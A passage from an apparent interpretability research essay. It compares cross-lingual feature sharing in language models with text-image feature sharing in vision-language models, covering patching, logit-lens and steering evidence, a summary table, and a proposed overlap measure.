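The last row is the least certain. In Gemma, patching changed at most 12% of outputs from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer changed only one position and one layer at a time, so the decision may depend partly on other tokens.

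The logit lens gave a similar result. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the combined probability of common English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the last layer. The English phase that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2 also occurs in Gemma, a newer model.

In Gemma, copying the whole vector or adding the average difference switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, but changing the dictionary features that Qian and Scherrer had identified switched only 0% to 5%. Lindsey and colleagues did change Haiku's output language through features, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing a model's output language with a small set of them. Both used cross-layer transcoders, while Qian and Scherrer used SAEs trained on the residual stream, so the type of dictionary may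 explain the difference. A dictionary can evidently miss a direction that strongly affects the output, so it could also miss one that text and images share.

### How images differ from another language

French and English text pass through the same tokeniser, and some names and numbers are the same tokens in both. Images share no tokens with text in LLaVA, which receives them as vectors with no vocabulary entries, or in Chameleon, which reserves separate tokens for them. Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model does, and the gap is larger for languages with different scripts. This suggests that smaller models depend more on surface similarities such as shared tokens. If so, a small VLM might share few features between text and images even if a large one shared many.

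The model is also trained on the same task in both languages, predicting the next word, so a feature that helps with French often helps with English. LLaVA, by contrast, learns to predict the text that follows a picture but not the picture's own patches. Chameleon does predict image tokens, but that is a very different task from predicting words.

A sentence and its translation usually have corresponding parts. Lindsey and colleagues could replace the features for smallness with features for heat at "small", "petit" or "小" because each prompt expresses smallness in one word. A horse in a photograph may cover 50 patches, and no single patch corresponds to the word "horse". The patches also represent the horse's exact outline and position, which have no standard wording. A model could therefore use the same features for everything a caption mentions and still need many others for the picture.

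Any sharing between languages has to arise inside the language model, but some of the similarity between pictures and words may come from a vision encoder trained on captions.

### Which findings have a counterpart for images

| Finding for languages | Evidence for text and images |
|---|---|
| Sharing is greatest in the middle layers | Tested, but the depth depends on the model and the measure |
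| Directions found in one language work in another | Tested, with good transfer for some concepts |
| Removing shared features harms probes in many languages | Tested only in part |
| A larger model shares a greater proportion of its features | No comparable count |
| The model settles on the form of its output late | No comparable layer map |

The results for depth only partly match those for languages. Routing in one mixture-of-experts model separated text from images most in the first and last layers, much like the pattern for languages. In LLaVA-OneVision, however, text and image vectors became more similar until late in the network. This would be expected if the last layers specialise in the form of the output, because a model that writes only text does not need to turn its visual tokens back into something specific to images. In Emu3, which also generates images, the similarity fell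 to zero by the last layer, although the two models differ in many other ways.

Transfer of directions is the closest parallel. Zeng and colleagues' text vectors steered images well on average but had to be applied more strongly than image vectors, and their image vectors worked less well on text. Lindsey and colleagues' synonym features took effect at about the same strength in every language. Directions for the same concept thus seem more interchangeable between languages than between text and images.

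Brinkmann and colleagues trained dictionaries mainly on English text, and these still reconstructed activations for other languages well at the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, however, dictionaries trained on text didn't fit ordinary visual tokens at any layer, though a poor fit doesn't rule out shared concepts.

In a partly similar removal test on embedding models, Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the single-modality features and could usually still match pictures with captions. For generative models, the equivalent of Brinkmann and colleagues' test would be to remove the features that influence both a text probe and an image probe, then measure the damage in each modality.

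No one seems to have published a count of the features that text and images share in models of different sizes. Krojer and colleagues' percentages for small and large VLMs come closest, but they measure how often visual tokens resemble suitable words, not how many features text and images share. Researchers could adapt Lindsey and colleagues' method by comparing each picture with a detailed description of it in several models of one family, using mismatched pairs as the baseline.

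Comparing pictures with text would require a different overlap measure, however. Suppose a picture activates 5,000 features, including all 500 that its description activates. Dividing the number of shared features by the number active on either one gives an overlap of only 10%. The share of the description's features that are also active on the picture would be 100%, which better reflects whether the model uses the same features for what the text mentions.
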